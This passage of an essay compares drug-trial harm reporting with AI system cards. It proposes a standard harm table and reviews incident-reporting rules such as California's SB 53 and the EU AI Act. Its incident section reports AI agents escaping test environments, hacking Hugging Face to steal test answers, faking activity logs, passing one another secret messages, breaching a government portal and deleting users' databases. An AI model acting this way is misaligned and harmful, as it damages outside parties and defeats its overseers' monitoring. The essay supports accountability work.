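- a monitoring system that lets regulators track missing results in each country
- better instructions for sponsors
- public figures, by the end of 2026, on how many trials have a summary of results available

The letter doesn't mention fines, but says national authorities are considering further measures. In November, Bruckner (2026) wrote in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* that the agency had started to deliver on its promises. It is too early to tell whether sponsors have responded.

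The planned public figures may also be hard to interpret. In the letter, the EMA promises to publish the number of trials with results, but not the number that were due to report. If the number with results rose from 400 to 600 while the number due rose from 800 to 1,500, the share of trials with results would fall from 50% to 40%. TranspariMED wants the agency to show which trials and sponsors have complied, and to have somebody check what sponsors upload.

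Some evidence suggests that contacting sponsors helps get trial results reported. After national regulators had earlier contacted sponsors, results were available for 45% of 577 trials in Belgium and about 230 of 300 in Denmark, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation. We can't tell from these figures how much of the reporting was due to the contact, because they include no comparison with similar trials whose sponsors weren't contacted.

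### Separating the effect of the fields from the threat of fines

The United States introduced its harm tables and its fines through the same law, so researchers can't separate their effects by comparing reporting before and after it. But the tables' fixed fields should change what a sponsor reports when it fills in an entry, while the fines should mainly give it a reason to submit one at all.

Riveros and colleagues sampled only trials that already had results on the registry. The threat of a fine may have helped get those results posted, but it can't easily explain why a trial's registry entry was more complete than its journal article. The registry's fields and the staff who check the entries are a better explanation. The comparison can't show how much each contributed, because every posted entry goes through both. CTIS can't show it either, because it has neither a template nor a review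 of content.

The effect of collecting fines is unknown, because the FDA has no record of collecting one. Pre-Notices may work because sponsors fear a fine, or because the letter reminds a busy hospital of a deadline it had forgotten. If sponsors mostly forget, a reminder without a legal threat would work nearly as well, but reminders will fail in the most important cases if sponsors are hiding bad results.

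The FDA messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers on the same day in March 2026. It could have learned more about whether such messages work by sending them to a randomly chosen half first and to the rest six months later. The difference in reporting between the two groups by September would have shown the effect of a reminder. The FDA could also have mentioned the daily fine in only a randomly chosen half of the messages, to test whether the threat increases reporting further.

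## What a harm table for an AI model would contain

A developer could put a harm table like those on ClinicalTrials.gov in every system card, but it would need more columns to record how the model was tested. Everyone in one group of a drug trial takes the same pill, whereas an AI developer can test a model with or without its filters, test a version it never releases, or use another AI model to do the grading. Any of these choices can change the harm count.

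A useful table would have ten columns. Six would give the result: harm type, severity, number of events, denominator, comparator, and margin of error. The other four would describe the test: which safeguards were on, the grader, the model snapshot, and any tests the developer planned but didn't report.

### Harm type and severity

The rows should list the same harms for every model. A missing result then leaves a visible gap, as it does on the trial registry, and a developer can't improve a score by moving some failures to another category. The list could start with the areas that system cards already cover, such as self-harm, weapons and misbehaving agents.

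Some rows need to be broken down by group, because a harm can fall mostly on one group of people. In November 2026, OpenAI published a card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 85% to 90% for the other racial groups in the card. A single detection rate would have hidden that gap. They credit OpenAI for publishing the card and note that other makers of such classifiers publish none, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better.

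The severity column separates a clumsy remark from dangerous advice. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, had people rate 1,250 answers from two OpenAI models as safe or as low, medium or high in severity. They found 141 harmful answers, of which 95 were low, 39 medium and 7 high. A pass-fail test would report only that 11% of the answers were harmful, and it would give the same figure for a model with 70 answers in the high group. (The researchers turned content filters off and used prompts written to cover every level of severity, so 11% isn't a rate for ordinary use.)

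Drug trials have a legal test for a serious event, but AI developers would have to define severity for each row of the table. High severity might mean giving a method of suicide in one row and sending a user's passwords to a stranger in another.

### Events, denominators and margins of error

The events column gives the number of failures. The denominator column gives the number of runs and what counted as a run, such as a reply, a conversation or a task. If the developer ran each scenario many times, the table should also give the number of scenarios and how many had at least one failure.

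The margin of error should account for repeated runs of the same scenario. For a row with no failures, the table should use the rule of three to give the highest failure rate that the result can't rule out. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a report should state what the margin covers. It might cover only the choice of test questions, or also day-to-day variation in the grader's verdicts.

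### The comparator

Researchers can give half the patients in a drug trial a placebo, but an AI model has no inert version to compare it with. Developers have three main alternatives, and each measures something different.

Comparing a new release with an earlier model shows whether it is better or worse, which helps customers decide whether to upgrade. But no single model card would reveal a slow decline over several releases. If five releases in a row each raise the failure rate by 20%, the fifth will fail about 2.5 times as often as the model that preceded all five. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar "ratcheting" effect in tests of dangerous abilities, where each model looks unremarkable compared with the one before it.

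Comparing a model's results with and without its safeguards shows how much an attacker could gain by getting past them. This comparison can mislead if removing the safeguards also damages the model. McCaslin and colleagues cite two chemical and biological tests in an OpenAI card in which the model scored higher with safeguards than without them.

A human baseline doesn't change with each model release, and it suits tests of whether a model can do something that few people can. But it depends heavily on who takes the test and how hard they try. Bored or rushed experts will score badly and make the model look more dangerous than it is. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, the time and resources they had, and how the developer motivated them.

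An earlier model is a sensible default comparison for harms to ordinary users, and the version without safeguards is better for deliberate misuse. Human scores are most useful when a developer's risk threshold refers to human experts. The developer should choose the comparison before seeing the results, since it could otherwise pick whichever makes the new model look best.

### Safeguards and snapshots

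The safeguards column lists the protections that were on during the test, such as a system prompt or a filter. They can matter more than the choice of model, as the consumer site's system prompt did in Anthropic's self-harm conversations.

The snapshot column identifies the exact version the developer tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders can connect published safety results to the models companies serve. It covered the public documents and programming interfaces of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

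| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can choose | 5 |
| Shows which version each general product name points to | 2 |
| Names the fixed version that it tested for safety | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders match the model being served to its safety results | 0 |

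The same product name can refer to different models over time. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A developer who built an app on that name in the first month would have been using a different model by the end, without changing any code.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5 is long and detailed, but it doesn't identify which dated version of the model produced its results. It gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while OpenAI's programming interface offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic is a partial exception in the table, because it names fixed versions and says it tested the final one. But some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores across several internal versions, including ones without safeguards.

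Even an exact name doesn't prove that the company is serving the model it tested. The company itself supplies the name, and it can change a filter or system prompt without touching the model. The same model can also behave differently when another company sells it. For example, Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's service doesn't have.

Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already solves part of the problem by labeling each deployment with a hash, a code computed from its contents. Any change produces a new label, so users can ask for the same version again, though they still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

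Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure and don't show that any company swapped a model to escape its safety results. One author did the scoring, although the other checked the evidence behind each score. They want companies to log every change to filters, prompts and similar components, to update their documents when a model's behavior drifts past a set limit, and to repeat the full safety tests after a large change in its abilities. In a harm table, the snapshot column should at least record whether the tested version is the one on sale.

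### The grader and its errors

When an AI model grades a test, the table should show how often the model is wrong. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this when harmful answers are rare. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the same 1,250 answers for four kinds of harm, 5,000 judgments in all, and it was 93% accurate. But their error counts imply that people had found harm in only 146 of the 5,000 cases, so a grader that marked everything safe would have been 97% accurate. GPT-5 missed 76 of the 146 and wrongly flagged 233 others.

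That grader would have roughly doubled the apparent number of harms. Other graders undercount harms. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked by hand 100 answers that its grader had marked harmful and 100 that it had marked safe. The grader was wrong about one of the first group and 13 of the second.

The paper's published harm rates could be much too low, although it calls them "mild under-estimates". If the grader marks 100 of 1,000 answers as harmful, and 13% of the other 900 are also harmful, it has missed 117 and the true total is more than double its count. This assumes that the sample of 100 answers marked safe was typical of all the answers marked safe.

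A table should give two error rates, the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. With both, readers can correct the result. If *t* is the true failure rate, *c* is the share of harmful answers caught and *f* is the share of safe answers wrongly flagged, the reported rate *r* is

*r* = *c* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

The first part is the real failures that the grader catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *t* gives

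*t* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

This is a standard correction for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders and provides a margin of error that also accounts for the limited number of answers people checked.

Each row needs its own error rates because errors vary by category. In the study by Hu and colleagues, answers about violence produced the most false alarms, and answers about sexual content produced the most misses. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tests automated graders on Chinese-language safety questions, found this variation too. When the researchers altered the questions, the graders disagreed with the reference labels more often in 45 of 49 combinations of grader and category.

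The error rates can also differ between the new model and its comparator. For example, a grader might miss more harm in a model that writes politely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore says that developers should justify using one set of error rates for several models.

### Tests planned but not reported

The last column gives how many tests the developer planned for each row and how many it reports, with a reason for any difference. Many reasons would be innocent, such as a test that broke or duplicated another.

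This column works only if the developer fixes the list of planned tests before testing starts. Otherwise, the developer can leave a test with a bad result off both counts. It could publish the list in advance or give a dated copy to an outside body, much as drug companies register a trial before enrolling patients. The list should cover the tests the developer intends to use in deciding whether to release the model, because including every informal test run while building it would bury the important ones.

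### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer releases a new model and fills in four rows. All the numbers below are invented. The first table gives the results.

| Harm | Low / medium / high severity | Failures and denominator | 95% margin | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Encouraging self-harm | 45 / 12 / 3 | 60 of 1,000 conversations (6%) | 4.7–7.6% | Earlier model: 80 of 1,000 (76 / 4 / 0) |
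| 2. Helping with biological weapons | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 of 400 requests | 0–0.75% | Same model without safeguards: 180 of 400 |
| 3. Obeying instructions hidden in a web page | 5 / 4 / 3 | 12 of 2,000 attempts (0.6%), in 8 of 40 scenarios (20%) | 10–35% of scenarios | Earlier model: 60 of 2,000 attempts, in 18 of 40 scenarios |
| 4. Exceeding permissions as an agent | 11 / 3 / 1 | 15 of 1,500 tasks (1%) | 0.6–1.6% | Earlier model: 30 of 1,500 |

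The second table describes the tests behind the same four rows. The developer released snapshot N-1001.

| Row | Safeguards on | Grader and its errors | Snapshot | Tests planned / reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard system prompt for both models | AI model; caught 80 of 100 harmful conversations, wrongly flagged 0 of 500 safe ones | N-1001 | 2 / 2 |
| 2 | Refusal training and a filter on requests | Two biologists, who agreed on 96% of answers | N-1001 | 1 / 1 |
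| 3 | New model: filter for hidden instructions. Earlier model: none | Software that checks whether the agent obeyed; no known errors | N-1001 | 1 / 1 |
| 4 | None beyond normal training | AI model; caught 70 of 100 violations, wrongly flagged 5 of 1,000 proper tasks | N-0912, from 19 days earlier | 3 / 2; the test of day-long tasks crashed |

The developer could combine all the results into one score and truthfully report that the model passed 98.2% of 4,900 safety tests, but readers would need the full table to see several of the model's problems.

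The pass rate on self-harm improved from 92% to 94%, but failures of medium or high severity rose from 4 to 15. Chance alone would produce a difference like that only about 2% of the time. A school choosing a chatbot might reasonably prefer the earlier model.

In the second row, the model gave no help with biological weapons, although the test can't rule out a failure rate of up to 0.75%. Without safeguards, it helped in 45% of cases. The model has dangerous knowledge, so its safety depends on the filter and the refusal training. A reader would want to know how hard people tried to get around them.

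In the third row, the new model had a filter and the earlier one didn't, so the filter might account for all of the large apparent improvement in resisting hidden instructions. The developer could find out by testing the new model without the filter. The 0.6% success rate per attempt also understates the risk from repeated attempts. With 50 attempts in each scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in a fifth of the scenarios.

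The improvement in the fourth row is larger than the raw rates suggest. The grader wrongly flags 0.5% of tasks done properly, so about half of the 15 failures are probably false alarms. The corrected rate is (1% − 0.5%) ÷ (70% − 0.5%), or about 0.7%. If the grader makes the same errors on both models, the same correction raises the earlier model's rate from 2% to about 2.2%. On that assumption, the failure rate fell by about two-thirds rather than half.

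The corrected figure is also less certain. Its margin of error, calculated with the method of Lee and colleagues, runs from zero to about 1.8%, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% in the table. These results may not apply to the model on sale, because the developer tested an older snapshot. The missing test involved day-long tasks, which give an agent more chances to exceed its permissions, so a customer planning to use the model for such tasks should ask for the result of a repeat test.

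### What existing proposals ask for

Medicine has reporting checklists for AI, but they cover studies such as clinical trials of AI tools and accuracy tests of diagnostic systems. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that none of them fits a test of an off-the-shelf model, and proposes seven extra fields that the existing checklists could adopt.

The most detailed standard made for system cards is STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

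- the threat that a test relates to, and what the test can show about it (3 criteria)
- how the developer built, graded and scored the test (9)
- the version tested, its safeguards, and how testers drew out its best performance (3)
- scores, margins of error and results under other conditions (3)
- human scores or another comparator (5)
- how the developer reached its conclusion, and what would have changed it (5)

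STREAM gives one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. Information counts only if it is in the system card, so a developer can't get credit for human scores that appear only in someone else's paper.

STREAM supplies most of the columns that describe a test. Because it was designed for tests that score a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, it has no list of harms or column for severity. It also has no criterion for listing planned tests. Under the closest criteria, developers should report results from important variations of a test, or say that they ran none, and state whether they registered their interpretation in advance.

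In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a much shorter format, a card that fits on about a page. They designed it after reviewing 68 papers on problems with AI reporting, and filled it in for several models from published information. Their EvalCards are separate from the Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues.

The safety section of these cards is thin. The one for OLMo 2, an open model, has a single safety row with a benchmark's name and a score of 80.6. The unit of measurement is listed as "N.A.", and the row has no number of failures, denominator, margin of error or comparator. The card for a small Qwen model has "N.A." in every safety field, next to eleven rows of results for its abilities. Those empty fields are useful because they show at a glance that the developer's report had no safety result to copy. Dhar and colleagues also want each card to link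 to a form for challenging its claims and to name the team that must respond, neither of which STREAM's criteria require.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is the proposal closest to a drug trial's harm table. It covers experiments in which researchers randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare them with people who don't have it. These experiments can have a control group, and can even use the same screen with the AI features turned off as a kind of placebo.

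One of its 33 guidelines concerns harms. Researchers should choose categories of harm in advance, such as loss of skill or too much reliance on the AI, and look for them in the same way in both groups. They should report all harms by group, with frequency, severity and duration, whether or not the differences are statistically significant. They should also check whether more people drop out of one group than the other, since that can be a sign of harm.

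Following these guidelines would have prevented several of the problems in the Vioxx and paroxetine articles. But they don't apply to model tests without human participants, which produce most of the results in a system card. They are also new, and nobody has tested whether following them improves research.

The table compares the three proposals with the ten columns.

| Column | STREAM | EvalCards | Guidelines for randomized trials |
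|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of harms | No | No | Partly: researchers choose categories in advance |
| Severity | No | No | Yes |
| Number of events | Partly: scores | Partly: scores | Yes |
| Denominator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comparator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Margin of error | Yes | No | Yes |
| Safeguards | Yes | No | No |
| Grader's errors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Snapshot | Yes | Partly: for outside assessments | Yes |
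| Planned tests | No | No | Yes: advance registration |

A developer could fill in most of a harm table by combining STREAM's description of the test with the trial guidelines' approach to harms. The main gap is a common list of harms with agreed levels of severity, which nobody supplies.

### Objections to a standard table

**A fixed list will miss new harms.** For example, a list written before the CoTControl benchmark would probably have had no row for a model's control over its written reasoning. A fixed list could even make developers more likely to miss new harms if they put all their effort into the rows they must fill.

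The trial registry avoids the problem by fixing the columns while letting sponsors add a row for any event. An AI table could have a set of required rows and a section for any other harms the developer found. Whoever maintains the required set could add a row when several developers report the same new harm. Developers should then test for that harm in the models they still sell, as well as in new ones. A table still can't replace open-ended testing, because someone has to notice a harm before it can be given a row.

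**Developers may train their models to pass the tests.** Unlike a pill, a model can learn what a test measures, because its developer can train it on the test questions or on very similar ones. The failure rate will then fall much further in the table than in real use. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that their proposal has this weakness. They suggest changing the tests regularly and giving qualified outsiders access to private ones, but say that neither would eliminate the problem.

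The table can list the same types of harm every year while the test prompts change. If a model fails 1% of last year's self-harm prompts and 6% of a new set written to be equally hard, the developer has probably trained it on something too close to the old set. Results on new prompts can't be compared directly with those from previous years, so the developer would have to run the earlier model on the new prompts too.

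Outsiders could also write new questions and run them on the model, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict outside testing in their terms of service. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against competing uses that could cover it. The two researchers propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight.

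**Developers may fill the table with boilerplate.** *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) on the site Hugging Face. Nearly all had a model card, and 75% had safety-specific fields. But those fields often held only a general warning, such as "may generate harmful content", with no description of any test or failure.

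Requiring two numbers in a column makes boilerplate harder to write, but the bigger risk is that developers won't fill in the table at all. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms completed by hand duplicate work and have seldom been adopted. They fill in their own cards automatically from existing sources where they can, and accept incomplete cards. Software could produce most of a harm table from the developer's test logs, but people would still have to define severity and check the grader.

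**Similar-looking numbers may come from different tests.** If one developer reports 4% failures on self-harm and another reports 8%, the second may have written harder prompts, much as a drug can seem to cause more dizziness because staff asked patients about it. Many readers will still conclude that the first model is twice as safe.

This is the most serious objection, because a standard format makes such comparisons look more trustworthy than they are. Reuel and colleagues record the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule behind each score, and flag differences in setup. That helps when two developers use the same public test, but many safety tests are private.

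A shared comparator would help readers compare results from private tests. Suppose both developers also run their self-harm prompts on the same open-weight model, which stays fixed because anyone can keep a copy. It fails 10% of the first developer's prompts and 40% of the second's. The first developer's model fails 40% as often as the shared one (4% against 10%), and the second developer's model fails only 20% as often (8% against 40%). The second developer's model may well be safer, despite its higher published failure rate.

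The method assumes that harder prompts affect all models in about the same way, which won't always be true. The two sets might also measure different things, such as how a model responds to a direct request and how it behaves late in a long conversation. Without a shared comparator or a shared test, readers should compare the new model with the comparator in its own row and should not rank developers.

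## Incident reports after release

A harm table covers only what planned tests can find. Once a drug is on sale, regulators also collect reports of harms that nobody was testing for. AI companies began to publish similar reports more regularly in 2026, after several of their models broke into other organizations' computers.

### How spontaneous reporting works

Suppose the blood pressure pill has been on sale for a year. An 81-year-old man who takes it with a heart drug faints in the shower, and his doctor suspects the pill. She fills in a form describing the patient, his drugs and what happened, and sends it to the FDA or the manufacturer. Regulators call this spontaneous reporting because nobody asked her to look for fainting.

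US doctors and patients can choose whether to report a drug's harms, but a manufacturer must report any harm it learns of. It has 15 days to do so if the reaction is serious and not on the label.

These systems grew out of the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative taken by pregnant women caused severe birth defects. The Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark set up the first national systems in the 1960s, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*.

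Spontaneous reports can reveal harms too rare for a trial to detect. They also cover people whom trials often exclude, such as pregnant women and very old patients, and drug combinations that no trial tested.

A regulator can look for suspicious patterns without knowing how many people take the drug. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports about the pill, and 50 of them (5%) mention fainting. If only 1% of the reports about all other drugs mention fainting, the pill's share is five times as high. That is a reason to investigate but not an estimate of risk, since the share could be high simply because the pill causes few other problems.

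### Unreported reactions and uncounted users

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed studies that compared the number of spontaneous reports with the number of reactions found or expected by other means. Across these studies, the median underreporting rate was 94%, with an interquartile range of 82% to 98%.

That range makes it very hard to estimate the number of cases from the number of reports. Fifty reports of fainting would represent about 280 cases if 82% went unreported, about 830 at the median rate, and 2,500 if 98% went unreported.

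Doctors often fail to report severe reactions too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels off. Of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% reached the national monitoring program. Some doctors don't recognize a reaction, and others recognize it but don't file a report. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives* describes a survey in which 50 of 132 health professionals said they had not always reported the reactions they suspected.

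Publicity can instead raise the count. Suppose 1,000 people on the pill faint every month and doctors normally report 50 of them. After a television program about the pill, they report 200. Reports have quadrupled, but the drug is no more dangerous. The comparison with other drugs doesn't solve the problem, because fainting now makes up 200 of 1,150 reports, or 17%.

The reports also lack a denominator, because nobody counts the people taking the drug. Researchers can sometimes use sales figures instead. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them. The difference between the two rates is an estimate of how many reactions went unreported.

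On March 11, 2026, the FDA launched a single platform for these reports, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. Before that, the agency handled about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, according to its announcement. The new system publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, and the FDA expects it to save about $120 million over five years. The agency acknowledges that the reports "have limitations", and the new system doesn't remove the main ones. It doesn't change what companies have to submit, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis, so outsiders will see the same incomplete reports sooner.

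### The incidents AI companies disclosed in 2026

The best-known AI incident of 2026 began as a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. In June and July, agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents left notes for one another, and about 700 joined the attack.

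OpenAI disclosed the attack and later set up a public page for similar cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by mid-October. In one that OpenAI rated critical, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

OpenAI was less open about an earlier episode, in May, when its agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers pieced together what had happened from the wiki's edit history and found about 17,000 posts. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

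Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the government didn't hear about it until September. Anthropic reviewed its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
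| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | May | By early September | September 4, by outside researchers |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | June to July | First irregular activity noticed in May | By July 21 |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | June | By September | To the Australian government in September |
| OpenAI model spends money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | Mid-October |
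| OpenAI's automated grader tries to upload fraudulent reports | October 6 | By mid-October | By mid-October |
| Claude models break into four outside systems | During earlier tests | In a later review of records | July 30 to September 9 |

In the cryptocurrency case, OpenAI took more than two months to discover the payment, then about two to six weeks to disclose it. A rule requiring publication within 15 days of discovery would have brought disclosure forward by a month at most. Better monitoring could have saved much more time. All four cases OpenAI published that week dated from June, but it didn't learn of three of them until August or September.

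Automated monitoring, like doctors, can fail to report problems. In the hospital data case, the model's written reasoning repeatedly included doubts about whether its actions were ethical. An AI grader read the model's work but didn't consistently flag the behavior. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations.

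Those changes will probably increase the number of incidents OpenAI finds, even if its models behave no worse. The cluster of cases in May and June may mean that the models were unusually reckless then, or that OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly after the Hugging Face attack.

The list of 19 cases also omits the number of tasks they came from. If OpenAI ran ten million agent tasks in that period and a rival ran one million, a rival with only five cases would look safer even though its models showed such behavior more often per task. A rival that published nothing would look safer still. OpenAI could make its count more useful by adding how many tasks it monitored each month and how many cases it reviewed but left out.

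Outside investigators can supply some of the missing context if the company lets them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Their report therefore has much more on what the agents did than on when OpenAI should have stopped them.

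Most of these events happened before release, in training or testing, so a drug company would have recorded their equivalents during a trial. A case from July is closer to a doctor's report. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, deleted users' files and entire databases without permission. A public monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists the case as *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). An AI system writes the monitor's explanation of why an event counts as an incident. The monitor draws on news articles, so it will miss a harm that no journalist covers, and publicity affects its counts even more than it affects the FDA's.

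### How incidents changed Anthropic's risk rating

In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" and cited incidents as a reason.

Anthropic had not meant to test the situation that led to the incidents. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment of the four cases, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. A planned test would have kept the models away from real systems, so it couldn't have shown what they would do to one by mistake.

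A test that finds no failures can't rule out rare ones, so incidents like these don't necessarily contradict earlier results. They still show that the behavior happens, and reading the reports can reveal why.

Anthropic's change is evidence that incident reports can affect a company's official verdict. But neither label has a number, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic's estimate of the risk rose. They also can't tell whether one incident would have been enough to change the label, or what it would take to reach the next level.

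### A proposed reporting system for AI

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a government reporting system for AI based on those for drugs, aviation and cybersecurity. It reviews 21 studies of existing systems and compares the design of 11.

Developers would have to report incidents, because they know the most about how their models work and fail. Businesses and individuals who use the models could report voluntarily. The FDA has similar rules for medical devices, which require manufacturers and hospitals to report but let patients choose whether to.

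The mandatory part would start with a narrow list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behavior by a model and security breaches. Gailmard and colleagues worry that a broad definition would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. The government would review the list regularly and could expand it as the agency gained experience. California has similarly expanded its data breach law, which now covers biometric data such as fingerprints.

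Companies may hide incidents if a report exposes them to lawsuits or fines. The proposal therefore includes a "safe harbor", which would protect a company from punishment if it reported promptly and had not been willfully negligent. It is based on a NASA program that lets pilots report their own mistakes without risking their licenses. That protection makes more sense for a company that makes an honest error than for one that repeatedly ignores warnings, and which companies it covered would depend largely on how regulators defined willful negligence.

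Existing agencies would handle incidents in their own fields, such as the FDA for a failure in an AI medical device. Researchers would get access to anonymized data. Gailmard and colleagues cite a group of academics who have investigated drug reactions since 1998 and found some that both trials and spontaneous reports had missed.

The paper acknowledges that incident reports can't show how large a risk is without information on how much people use a model. Developers have those figures, so a reporting form could require them. Getting usage figures should be easier than in medicine, where a company knows how many pills it sold but not how many people took them.

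A bigger problem is that the proposal covers events after deployment. Read strictly, it would exclude the Hugging Face attack, which happened during an internal test. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a shorter brief by three of the same researchers, argues that the most serious risks often emerge only after deployment. The cases from 2026 suggest that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, so the duty to report should depend on what the model did rather than whether it had been released.

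### What California requires companies to report

California already requires developers of frontier models to report some incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
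- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- developers or users lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

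At a hearing on August 10, an official from that office said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The conditions on weights and loss of control require an injury, and nobody is known to have been injured. The known damage was far below the level of a catastrophe.

The condition on deception is harder to rule out. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs during a test. The test was meant to measure their hacking skills, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had designed it to elicit deception. It is also debatable whether the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. METR's report came out in late August, after the hearing.

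The legislature could have chosen a lower threshold. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) contrasts this with New York's bill, which also covered hacking incidents that could lead to serious harm. The emergency office defends the narrower approach, saying to Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

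A narrow reporting law reduces paperwork, but it can leave out near misses, which are often the most useful incidents to report. Aviation authorities collect reports of narrowly avoided collisions, even when no one is hurt, because a similar incident could kill hundreds of people.

### How the European Union's rules differ

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In most respects, the Act defines these incidents more broadly than California does.

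| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury | Only after loss of control, interference with weights or a catastrophe | Any death or serious harm to health that AI directly or indirectly causes |
| Property damage | Only in a catastrophe, above $1 billion | Serious harm to property or the environment |
| Critical infrastructure | No separate category | Serious and irreversible disruption |
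| Fundamental rights | Not covered | Breaches of EU laws that protect them |
| A model deceiving its developer | Covered under some conditions | No separate category |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | "Without undue delay" |

The difference matters for ordinary users. If a chatbot's advice contributed to a suicide, the case could count as a serious incident in the EU. It probably wouldn't in California, because nobody had lost control of the model in the usual sense. GPT-5.6 Sol's deletion of databases would count in the EU if the damage were serious enough, but in California only if it exceeded $1 billion.

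The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models adds specific deadlines. A company that follows it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

It is less clear whether the EU rules would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A cyberattack by a model could fall under the five-day deadline, but the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A regulator could argue that a test stops being internal once the model attacks another company. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet put the model on the market.

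### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

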